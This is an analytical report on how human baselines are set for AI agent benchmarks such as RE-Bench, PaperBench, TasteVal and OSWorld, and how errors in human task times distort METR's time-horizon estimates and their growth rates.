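A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on what they want and respond to their feedback. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require contact with the client, and GDPval's instructions contain all the necessary context. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened those instructions to an average of 42% of their original length. Freelancers also depend on their reputation, and few clients would keep hiring one who failed on almost 60% of projects, as Fable 5.2 does on the Remote Labor Index.

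Even a perfectly reliable agent would not necessarily earn what human freelancers were paid for the same work. A client pays $200 for a logo because a person's time is expensive. If anyone can rent a model that makes an equally good logo for $5, competition will push the price towards $5 plus the cost of checking the logo, and most of the gain will go to clients.

A high score on paid tasks doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful to an employer either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

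## What research engineers achieve in a fixed time

Open-ended research tasks, such as those in RE-Bench, have no end point, unlike a freelance job, which ends when the client accepts the work. The human baseline for these tasks is therefore either the best result people reach within a time limit, such as eight hours, or a curve showing how their score rises with the hours they work.

### A score that keeps rising

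Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to train a model, and an expert cuts this to 30 minutes after four hours of work and to 20 minutes after twelve hours. The task is four hours long if the target is a 30-minute run and twelve hours long if the target is a 20-minute run. When METR estimates time horizons, it avoids having to choose a target by rating every RE-Bench task at eight hours and taking the target from people's scores.

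A curve of score against time keeps information that a single target throws away. The scores below are invented:

| Hours worked | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's score | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Person's score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Given equal time, the agent scores higher than the person for the first four hours and lower from eight hours on. An evaluator can also compare how long each takes to reach the same score, but the result depends on the score chosen. The agent reaches 0.40 in one hour, more than five times as fast as the person, who needs between five and six hours. But the agent takes 32 hours to reach 0.55, four times as long as the person.

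Results on different tasks come in different units, so evaluators usually rescale them before averaging. One way is to set the starting point at 0 and an expert's result at 1:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (expert's result − starting result)

If the agent gets the 60-minute script down to 30 minutes and the expert gets it down to 20, the agent scores 0.75. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the time counts equally, it would score 0.63. The expert is ahead on both scales, but the choice of scale affects the size of the gap and can change an average over several tasks.

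### Early leads and later gains

METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven open-ended tasks. They include speeding up code for graphics processors, repairing a corrupted model and fine-tuning a language model to answer questions, according to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with METR's Neev Parikh. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the tasks give the agent a scoring function that measures its performance perfectly. The agent can therefore check its progress and drop ideas that don't help.

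METR compared the agents with professional machine learning researchers, who had eight hours per attempt and could use language models. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the researchers scored higher when both had more time. According to Cognitive Revolution, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 ranked between the 10th and 40th percentile of the researchers at eight hours. An agent at the 40th percentile outscores two in five researchers, but it would still usually fail the task in METR's time-horizon calculation, where passing requires the average human score.

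These agent results are now out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

PaperBench shows the same early lead over a longer period. Agents must replicate 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference, writing all the code from scratch. Each paper has a rubric, developed with one of its authors, that divides the work into small requirements, 8,316 across all 20 papers. A language model judges whether the agent's work meets each requirement, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met. The weights reflect importance, not difficulty, so equal gains in score can take very different amounts of work.

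Starace and colleagues recruited eight people for the human baseline who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Cornell. All had passed a CV screen and a technical test. Between them, they made three separate attempts to replicate each of four papers, and each person got papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants.

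After the first week, Starace and colleagues graded the three attempts at each paper and extended only the best one. One of the four extended attempts ended at 24 hours, so the 48-hour comparison covers three papers. On those papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended, such as overnight, so participants worked for less than 48 hours.

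o1 was ahead early on, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that people start slowly because they first have to digest the paper. More time helped o1 very little. Over all 20 papers, raising its limit from 12 to 36 hours increased its average from 24.4% to 26.0%. Changing the scaffold helped much more. With a simpler scaffold that let the model stop early, o1 had averaged only 13.2%.

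The comparison favours the people in that their curve shows the best of three attempts, while o1's shows the average of three runs. A typical doctoral student would have overtaken o1 later, or perhaps not within 48 hours.

If an agent stops improving after an hour, an evaluator could also give it 36 one-hour runs instead of one 36-hour run and keep the best result. This works only if the agent has some way to identify its best attempt. On most RE-Bench tasks it can use the scoring function, but PaperBench hides the rubric from the agent.

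### Experts who choose the experiments

RE-Bench and PaperBench test two skills together, deciding what to try and getting the code to work. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measures only the first, which they call experimental research taste.

The test-taker, a person or a model, reads the task and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The test-taker then designs the next experiment. The coding agent is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Each attempt may use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours.

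The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn designed them so that the best possible score is far above what experts reach, which leaves room to measure models that are better than people. They have not released the tasks, to keep models from learning the answers in training.

The 24 experts had done research directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. They were closer to specialists than PaperBench's doctoral students were. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

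The main measure compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours, while the model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Its performance multiplier is the ratio of the final scores, 1.5/1.0, or 1.5.

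This comparison fails when the model and the expert are far apart. A model that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier however bad its result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with the closest of three references by release date: GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 or the expert baseline, which they date to the release of Opus 4.8. They then convert the result into multiples of the expert baseline.

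They tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the experts' computing time to reach the same score. o1's multiplier was 0.07, so the best expert needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in the full 40. The two models were released less than two years apart, but their multipliers differ 33-fold, so the agent results from RE-Bench and PaperBench are a poor guide to current models.

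A model's compute multiplier can grow faster than its final score because progress on a task slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that improves its final score from 0.9 to 1.0 has gained 11%, but its compute multiplier has doubled, from 0.5 to 1. A compute multiplier of 2.3 therefore does not mean that the results were 2.3 times as good. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

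In some respects the experts still worked better than the models. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

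Neither the experts nor the models produced radically new methods. Of the experts' final submissions, 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed part of a known technique. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in 540 submissions from models.

The tasks also suit models because they come with a quick and accurate score. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. No expert attempted these versions, so the lower figure compares a model that didn't know the scoring method with experts who did, and the experts might have lost just as much without it.

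### The best expert, the median or one at random

When each task has several human attempts, an evaluator has to decide which one the agent must beat. The next table shows how much this choice can matter. Three invented experts and an agent each have 40 hours of computing, and the agent finishes with a score of 0.8.

| Standard | Expert's final score | Agent's score relative to the expert's | When the better side reached the other's final score | Agent's compute multiplier |
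|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert | 1.0 | 0.8 | Expert, after 20 hours | 0.5 |
| Median expert | 0.6 | 1.3 | Agent, after 10 hours | 4 |
| Weakest expert | 0.4 | 2 | Agent, after 5 hours | 8 |

The same agent is half as efficient as the best expert and four times as efficient as the median one. It is more efficient than a randomly chosen expert two times in three, and the geometric mean of its three efficiency multipliers is 2.5. If a report included only one of these comparisons, the agent could appear clearly worse or clearly better than experts.

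The best of a few experts is also not necessarily among the best in the field. On average, the best of k people ranks at the k/(k + 1) point of the population they come from, which is the 67th percentile for two people, the 75th for three and the 90th for nine. TasteVal had about three experts per task, so its baseline is roughly an expert at the 75th percentile of those Jaffe and Sherburn could have recruited. The top researchers in a field may be much better. Recruiting more experts would raise the baseline even if the models stayed the same.

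The evaluator also has to decide which of the agent's runs to count. Suppose an agent is exactly as good as the experts and all attempts are independent. If the evaluator keeps the best of m agent runs and the best of k human attempts, the agent wins with probability

m / (m + k)

because each of the m + k attempts is equally likely to be the best.

| Comparison | Chance that an equally good agent wins |
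|---|---|
| One run against one random expert | 50% |
| One run against the median of three experts | 50% |
| One run against the best of three experts | 25% |
| Best of six runs against the best of three experts | 67% |

PaperBench and TasteVal are closest to the third row because both compare the agent's average result across runs with the best human attempt. This comparison accounts for some of the human lead over o1 in PaperBench. It also puts the models at a disadvantage in TasteVal, which strengthens the finding that Opus 5.5 is ahead. Opus 4.8, with a compute multiplier of 0.84, fell short of the best expert but may well have beaten a typical one.

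A laboratory deciding whether an agent could do the work of one of its researchers would want to compare the agent with a random or median expert. The best expert is the better standard for a claim that agents have overtaken people, provided the evaluator states how many people took part.

Experts and models can also be compared at equal spending. An expert's attempt on TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including a salary of $119 an hour, so the average attempt took at most about 77 hours of paid work. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run the model 32 times and keep the attempt with the best score on the validation data, a set of examples for checking progress. The gain would be smaller than the formula predicts, because runs of the same model tend to produce similar ideas.

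### Tasks that only people can score

Much research has no scoring function, and METR has begun to test this kind of work alongside coding and optimization. Its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments.

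Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two comparisons of judgement from METR's November 2026 results. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

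The result for test design is striking, but it provides less of a human baseline than the result for arguments. Most first drafts by people may not be useful either. To measure how far behind the models are, METR's researchers would have to score designs that skilled people produced in a fixed time alongside the models' designs, without knowing which were which. Scoring arguments allows a direct comparison because people and models do the same task, but the correct answer is a matter of judgement. If it comes from other people's ratings, even an excellent judge can't agree with it more closely than those people agree with one another.

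On TasteVal, by contrast, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than the best expert. The difference probably lies in the feedback. A model on TasteVal gets a reliable score after each experiment and can correct a poor choice, while someone designing a new test has to judge its usefulness without such a score. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they don't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whom Newsroom America cites, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

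### When the people use AI too

The people in all three benchmarks had some help from AI. RE-Bench and PaperBench allowed general assistants, and TasteVal gave every expert the same coding agent. These human scores go out of date as the tools improve.

In METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script, people using Fable 5 reached the same score 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. The speedup could be larger or smaller at another score. TasteVal similarly compares computing time at the same score.

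The budget in the pilot was eight hours of active human time. Time when the AI worked while the participant did something else did not count, so a model that works longer without supervision can improve the result without using more of the budget. PaperBench counted the time a participant's experiments ran unattended as working hours, so the hours in the two studies aren't comparable.

The pilot compares two models as assistants and can't show how much the participants contributed. To measure that, METR would need a third group of runs in which Fable 5 worked on the script alone. If those runs did as well as the people with Fable 5, the human score would reflect the model's ability. A group without any AI would make the result easier to compare with baselines such as HCAST's, but many engineers are no longer willing to work that way.

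## Baselines for computer-use tasks

In a computer-use task, an agent uses ordinary programs and websites as a person would, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. Examples include adding page numbers to a document and finding the date of an online order. The agent usually receives a screenshot, a text description of the buttons and fields on the page, or both. It replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. Most early tasks take people a few minutes at most and require no professional training.

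An expert at a computer-use task is someone who knows the particular program, much as a maintainer knows a codebase. Someone who edits photographs every day in GIMP, a free image editor, can darken a picture in seconds, while an equally capable person who has never opened it has to search the menus. A benchmark that covers ten programs might need ten kinds of expert, but evaluators have mostly tested students.

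Computer-use baselines have mostly recorded how often people succeed, not how long they take. Early agents failed most tasks that people could do quickly, so success rates were enough to show the difference. A newcomer's time is also a poor measure of the work itself, because newcomers spend much of it finding the right menu. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) checked about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks and found clear human times for each difficulty level in only one. It wrongly lists OSWorld and WebArena, two of the most widely used computer-use benchmarks, among those whose papers give no human times.

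### The students behind the human scores

WebArena has working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and GitLab, where programmers store and review code. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) had five computer science graduate students attempt 170 of the 812 tasks. Half of the students' failures were slips, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other people might score differently, since an average user may not know what a merge request is.

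*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks in desktop programs such as GIMP, the LibreOffice office suite and the Thunderbird email program. The researchers tested computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. For comparison, the researchers also timed people on 100 WebArena tasks.

| Tasks | People | Success rate | Time |
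|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 170 tasks | Five graduate students | 78% | 110 seconds on average |
| WebArena, 100 tasks timed for OSWorld | Students | 88% | 35 seconds (median) |
| OSWorld, all 369 tasks | Students new to the software | 72% | 112 seconds (median) |

The two WebArena times differ threefold, but one is an average and the other a median. If the times are lognormal, σ = 1.5, which is plausible for a mixture of short and long tasks, would explain the whole difference. An evaluator who took 110 seconds as the typical length of a WebArena task would overestimate it about threefold.

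OSWorld's 72% human baseline comes from students who were new to the programs. They succeeded on 85% of the tasks that took up to a minute but on only 50% of those that took more than three minutes. Regular users of the programs would presumably do better, so an agent that scores above 72% does not necessarily outperform them.

### From 12% to 86%

In the original papers, the best agents completed 12% of OSWorld's tasks and 14% of WebArena's. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, and the top agent completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

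These scores are well above the students' 72%, but the students did the original tasks. Epoch AI notes that one major update affected most of the task instructions and that about 10% have changed since then. WebArena also has a revised version, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and reference answers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it as more reliable than the original. An exact comparison would require testing people again on the revised tasks.

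### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim using a policy document, emailed receipts, bank records and an earlier report.

Two annotators assigned each task a time range for a skilled user, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". XLANG Lab took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints. According to the paper, the annotators timed the tasks, but the ranges are so wide that the results are closer to estimates. If both annotators chose "2–5 hours", the recorded length would be 3.5 hours, although the task might take two hours or five.

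Agents completed fewer of the tasks that take people longer:

| Human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Some of this decline may come from the scoring. A task has 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent must pass all of them. If longer tasks have more checkpoints, agents would complete fewer of the longer tasks even if they did each part equally well.

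XLANG Lab also compared how long tasks take people with five models' average partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint passed. The average was below 30% for 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours. But it was also below 30% for 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, and above 70% for only 11% of them. XLANG Lab concludes that a task's difficulty for people only partly predicts agents' success, because perception and interaction also matter. A person can easily close a moving pop-up or check an edited video by watching it, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do either reliably.

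The conclusion is plausible, but the figures for short tasks are weak evidence for it. The published percentages imply that only nine tasks take people less than half an hour, so the 11% represents one task. The standard for "easy" was also hard to meet, since the five models averaged about 37% across the whole benchmark.

Scores have risen since then. The best model in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, with a partial score of 77.9%, though Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of the tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. Results for the newest models are available on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in which agents can also use code and other tools. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at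 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%.

### Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind.

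For OSWorld, METR divided the students' times by their 72% success rate to account for time spent on failed attempts, which it leaves out of its software task lengths. This correction lengthens OSWorld's horizons by a factor of 1.4, so the gap would have been slightly larger without it.

METR had only each agent's overall score on OSWorld and WebArena, which is not enough to estimate β, the steepness of the success curve. It instead used the average value from its software tasks, equivalent to about 0.87 in the time-horizon formula. METR therefore assumed, without testing, that the time a task takes humans predicts failure as well in computer use as in software.

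Xie and colleagues' results allow a rough test. An agent based on GPT-4V completed 17% of the tasks that took people up to a minute, 13% of those that took one to three minutes, and 5% of those that took longer. If typical times in the three groups were 35, 104 and 400 seconds, β would be about 0.6. Longer tasks were harder for the agent, but its success rate fell less steeply with task length than METR assumed, especially below three minutes.

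METR's page on time horizons still refers readers to the 2025 study for other domains. Its result can be roughly updated by treating every task in a benchmark as if it had the median length t. An agent with a success rate of p then has a horizon of

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The table uses β = 0.87 and METR's correction for the OSWorld times. The 2025 score is approximate, based on Epoch AI's statement that the best systems scored a little over 40%.

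| Benchmark | Score | Median task length | Computer-use horizon | Software horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, 2025 | 41% | 2.6 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 110 minutes | 65 |
| OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | 86% | 2.6 minutes | 21 minutes | 27 hours | 77 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 96 minutes | 65 minutes | 27 hours | 25 |

The 27-hour figure is the longest horizon METR found for public models in November 2026, so the last two ratios compare different models. Computer-use horizons have clearly grown, from under two minutes to somewhere between 20 minutes and an hour. Software horizons have also grown, by about 15-fold, so it is unclear how much the gap has narrowed.

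The OSWorld-Verified estimate is the less reliable of the two for 2026 because it extrapolates far beyond the length of most tasks. With β = 0.6, the horizon would be 53 minutes and the ratio would be 31. The OSWorld 2.0 estimate depends much less on β because the score is close to 50%, but the human times are rough and Anthropic modified the tasks.

Part of the improvement may also come from agents bypassing the visible interface. On 71% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or direct connections to the programs.

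METR has suggested that poor perception is one cause of the gap. Xie and colleagues found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures they examined. Poor perception can't fully explain the short horizons on WebArena, where an agent can select a button by its number in a text description of the page.

### A pop-up that moves

A time horizon is meaningful only if agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. This broadly holds for METR's software tasks, but in computer use, two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Xie and colleagues found that agents could force a program to close with a typed command, which people found harder, but struggled to erase the highlighting in a document, which people found easy.

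In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to select a suite at a Paris hotel on a travel website, but first it must close an advertisement that keeps moving around the screen. A person follows the advertisement and clicks its close button. The agent takes a screenshot and works out where the button is, but the button has moved by the time it clicks.

If the button is w pixels wide and moves sideways at v pixels per second, a click aimed at its centre will hit only if the delay is shorter than

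w / (2v)

If a 30-pixel button moves at 100 pixels per second (invented figures), a click aimed at its centre must land within 0.15 seconds of the screenshot. A model usually takes far longer than that to analyse a screenshot, and more reasoning adds to the delay. The pop-up adds little to the time a person needs but can stop an agent completely.

Some agents get around such obstacles. Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with continuously moving displays, compared with 13% of all tasks. In one of them, a game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, it wrote a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. The time a person takes on a task can't predict whether an agent will find such a workaround.

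If enough tasks contain obstacles like this, the time horizon is no longer meaningful. Suppose 40% of tasks at every length have a moving pop-up, and an agent fails all of those tasks and passes the rest. It then succeeds on 60% of tasks whether they take two minutes or two hours. Because its success rate never falls to 50%, it has no 50% horizon. If 60% of tasks had pop-ups, the same agent would succeed on 40% of tasks at every length and would again have no 50% horizon.

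METR found a similarly weak relationship when it measured task size by video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores, METR estimated that the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. For this reason, it left video questions out of its main comparison. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, since a viewer can skip to the relevant part.

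METR generally excluded a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. It could not apply this test to OSWorld or WebArena because it lacked results for individual tasks, and it put collecting those results at the top of its list of future experiments.

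## How baseline choices move time horizons and their growth

Some baseline choices make METR's task lengths too long, such as timing people who are new to a project. Others make them too short, such as averaging only the successful attempts. Either kind of error changes every model's time horizon, but it changes the growth rate only if it is proportionally larger or smaller on long tasks than on short ones.

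### From wrong lengths to a wrong trend

Let t be a task's true length, the time a typical member of the reference population would need, and let r be the length METR records. An agent's predicted success rate is then

p = 1 / (1 + (r/h)^β)

where h is the agent's measured horizon. Suppose every recorded length is c times the true length, so r = c × t. Then r/h equals t/(h/c), so the agent's true horizon is h/c. Every agent's measured horizon is therefore c times its true one. On the logarithmic scale of METR's trend, this adds log c to every point, so the fitted line moves up or down but keeps its slope, and the doubling time doesn't change.

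Now suppose the error depends on the length of the task:

r = c × t^γ

If γ (gamma) is below 1, METR understates long tasks relative to short ones. If γ is above 1, METR overstates them. Putting this into the curve gives

measured horizon = c × (true horizon)^γ

On a logarithmic scale, each true doubling counts as γ doublings, so

measured doubling time = true doubling time / γ

A true doubling time of four months appears as 4.4 months with γ = 0.9 and as 3.6 months with γ = 1.1. SWE-bench Verified is an extreme case because its annotators' times rose so much faster than contractors' times that γ was about 2.5.

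The formula explains Kwa's argument that the roughly 10,000-fold range of METR's task lengths makes the long-run trend less sensitive to errors in those lengths. For γ to be 0.9, METR would have to understate the lengths of the longest tasks by a factor of 10,000^0.1, or 2.5, relative to the shortest. The factor would have to be 100 to halve the measured growth rate.

Estimates of recent growth are much more sensitive to baseline errors, because they cover a narrower range of horizons. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the error rises steadily from zero on the shortest tasks to a twofold overstatement on the longest, and that true horizons double every four months.

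| Range of task lengths | γ | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 1.08 | 3.7 months |
| 100-fold | 1.15 | 3.5 months |
| 10-fold | 1.30 | 3.1 months |

The longest time horizon rose about 15-fold from o3 in April 2025 to the best public models of November 2026, so the last row is closest to the recent trend.

An error may also affect only the longest tasks, for example because METR had to estimate their lengths. If METR records those tasks as twice as long as they are, models with horizons in that range gain about one false doubling, and older models gain nothing. The damage again depends on how many doublings the trend covers:

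| Period | Measured doublings | Measured doubling time | Doubling time if one is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years, from GPT-2 (2 seconds) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | 14.4 | 5.8 months | 6.3 months |
| Two years of doubling every four months | 6 | 4 months | 4.8 months |
| One year of doubling every four months | 3 | 4 months | 6 months |

These figures compare only the first and last models, whereas METR fits a line through all of them. If the models are evenly spaced in time and the newest fraction f of them each carry one false doubling, the fitted line gains

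6 × f × (1 − f)

false doublings over the whole period. That is about half a doubling if the error affects the newest tenth of the models, and 1.1 if it affects the newest quarter.

An error in the growth rate distorts forecasts much more than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, one more doubling would be needed and the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

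### Random errors in task lengths

METR's task lengths contain random errors even without a consistent bias, because each comes from a few people's times or from an estimate. In the 2025 data, these errors made little difference to the trend. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor, based on how much baseline times vary, and recalculated when the time horizon would reach one month. They repeated this 10,000 times. In separate tests, they varied the choice of tasks, runs and models, and the settings of the fit. Overall, they put the date around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

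In the January notes from METR (2026), Kwa writes that the random errors in human times had minimal impact. The test did not cover errors that get larger or smaller as tasks get longer, because each task's random factor was independent of its length. The 2025 paper acknowledges that systematic biases could matter more.

By March 2026, random errors had become a bigger problem because the best model's horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks. The longest recorded lengths tend to be overestimates, so a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit.

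Random errors in task lengths also flatten the fitted curve. If METR records a hard ten-hour task as a one-hour task, the model appears to fail at something easy, which lowers the fitted slope β. If a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 9^(1/β) hours, which is 9 hours when β is 1 but 15.6 hours when β is 0.8. For a model that passes most of the suite, there are few longer tasks to correct this overestimate.

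In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry estimated the size of the effect with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He could not remove the errors from the recorded lengths, but he could add more. At each level of added noise, he made 200 altered copies of the data, recalculated the horizons and fitted the formula

horizon with added noise = measured horizon × e^(bλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise and b is estimated for each model. At λ = 1, the added errors match the ones Barry thinks the data already contain. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates the formula to data without errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, the result implies that e^b is about 1.57. Dividing the measured horizon of 12 hours by 1.57 gives 7 hours and 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%.

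The estimate is very uncertain. When Barry added errors of the existing size, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. He therefore can't rule out a true reduction from zero to 60%, which would put the horizon between about 5 and 12 hours.

A second result makes a shorter horizon more plausible. Barry also fitted the curve with the same β for every model, so that errors could not flatten one model's curve without flattening the others. This version predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's usual one. It gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours before correcting for noise and 7 hours and 51 minutes after. The correction narrowed the gap between the two methods from more than three hours to 13 minutes.

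For models before Opus 4.5, the noise correction made little difference to the 50% horizon. It therefore acts like an error in only the longest tasks, so it slows measured growth. Shortening Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% removes about 0.65 of a doubling. If horizons had doubled every four months for two years, that loss would lengthen the doubling time to about 4.5 months. Barry's simpler test, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, removed only 0.15 to 0.23 of a doubling.

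Random errors have the opposite effect on 80% horizons, lowering them when models fail tasks whose lengths METR has understated. The correction raised Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour and 16 minutes.

A few tasks with an assigned length can affect a model's time horizon as much as all of this noise. When Barry recalculated the horizons without the tasks that METR has made public, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were removed.

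| RE-Bench task | Success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to chat | 0% | 100% |
| Get an older model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry considers the scores legitimate. He suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon. Nobody measured how long a typical researcher needs to reach the passing score on these tasks, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon depends partly on the designers' choice of an eight-hour limit.

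### Treating human times as uncertain

METR's published intervals for time horizons reflect the choice of tasks but not the uncertainty in human times. When ErnestScribbler added that uncertainty in November 2026, the intervals became 14% wider. The increase is modest because the choice of tasks already makes the intervals very wide. For example, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes.

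ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds, roughly as if everyone METR timed were one standard deviation faster or slower than average. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time hardly changed, as the derivation predicts for an error shared by all tasks.

One way to compare the size of these effects is to express them as months of AI progress:

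months = log₂(factor) × doubling time

The table uses a doubling time of four months.

| Change to the human times | Effect on 50% horizons | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean | about 25% longer | 1.3 |
| Count failed attempts | 28% to 47% longer | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models | 0.6 to 0.9 |
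| Remove random errors | 36% shorter for Opus 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Make everyone one standard deviation faster or slower | 2.3 times shorter or longer | 4.8 |

Some of these corrections offset each other. Removing random errors shortens Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.6 hours, and counting failed attempts would lengthen it. If the two corrections multiply, the result is about 10 to 11 hours, close to the 12 hours METR reported.

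Counting failed attempts should have little effect on the growth rate. Even if it raised the time horizons of the weakest models by 28% and the strongest by 47%, total growth over the whole trend would increase by only 0.2 of a doubling. One would expect a larger effect, because the eight-hour limit on baseliners makes long tasks look shorter. The effect is probably small because METR estimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks, so the limit never shortened them.

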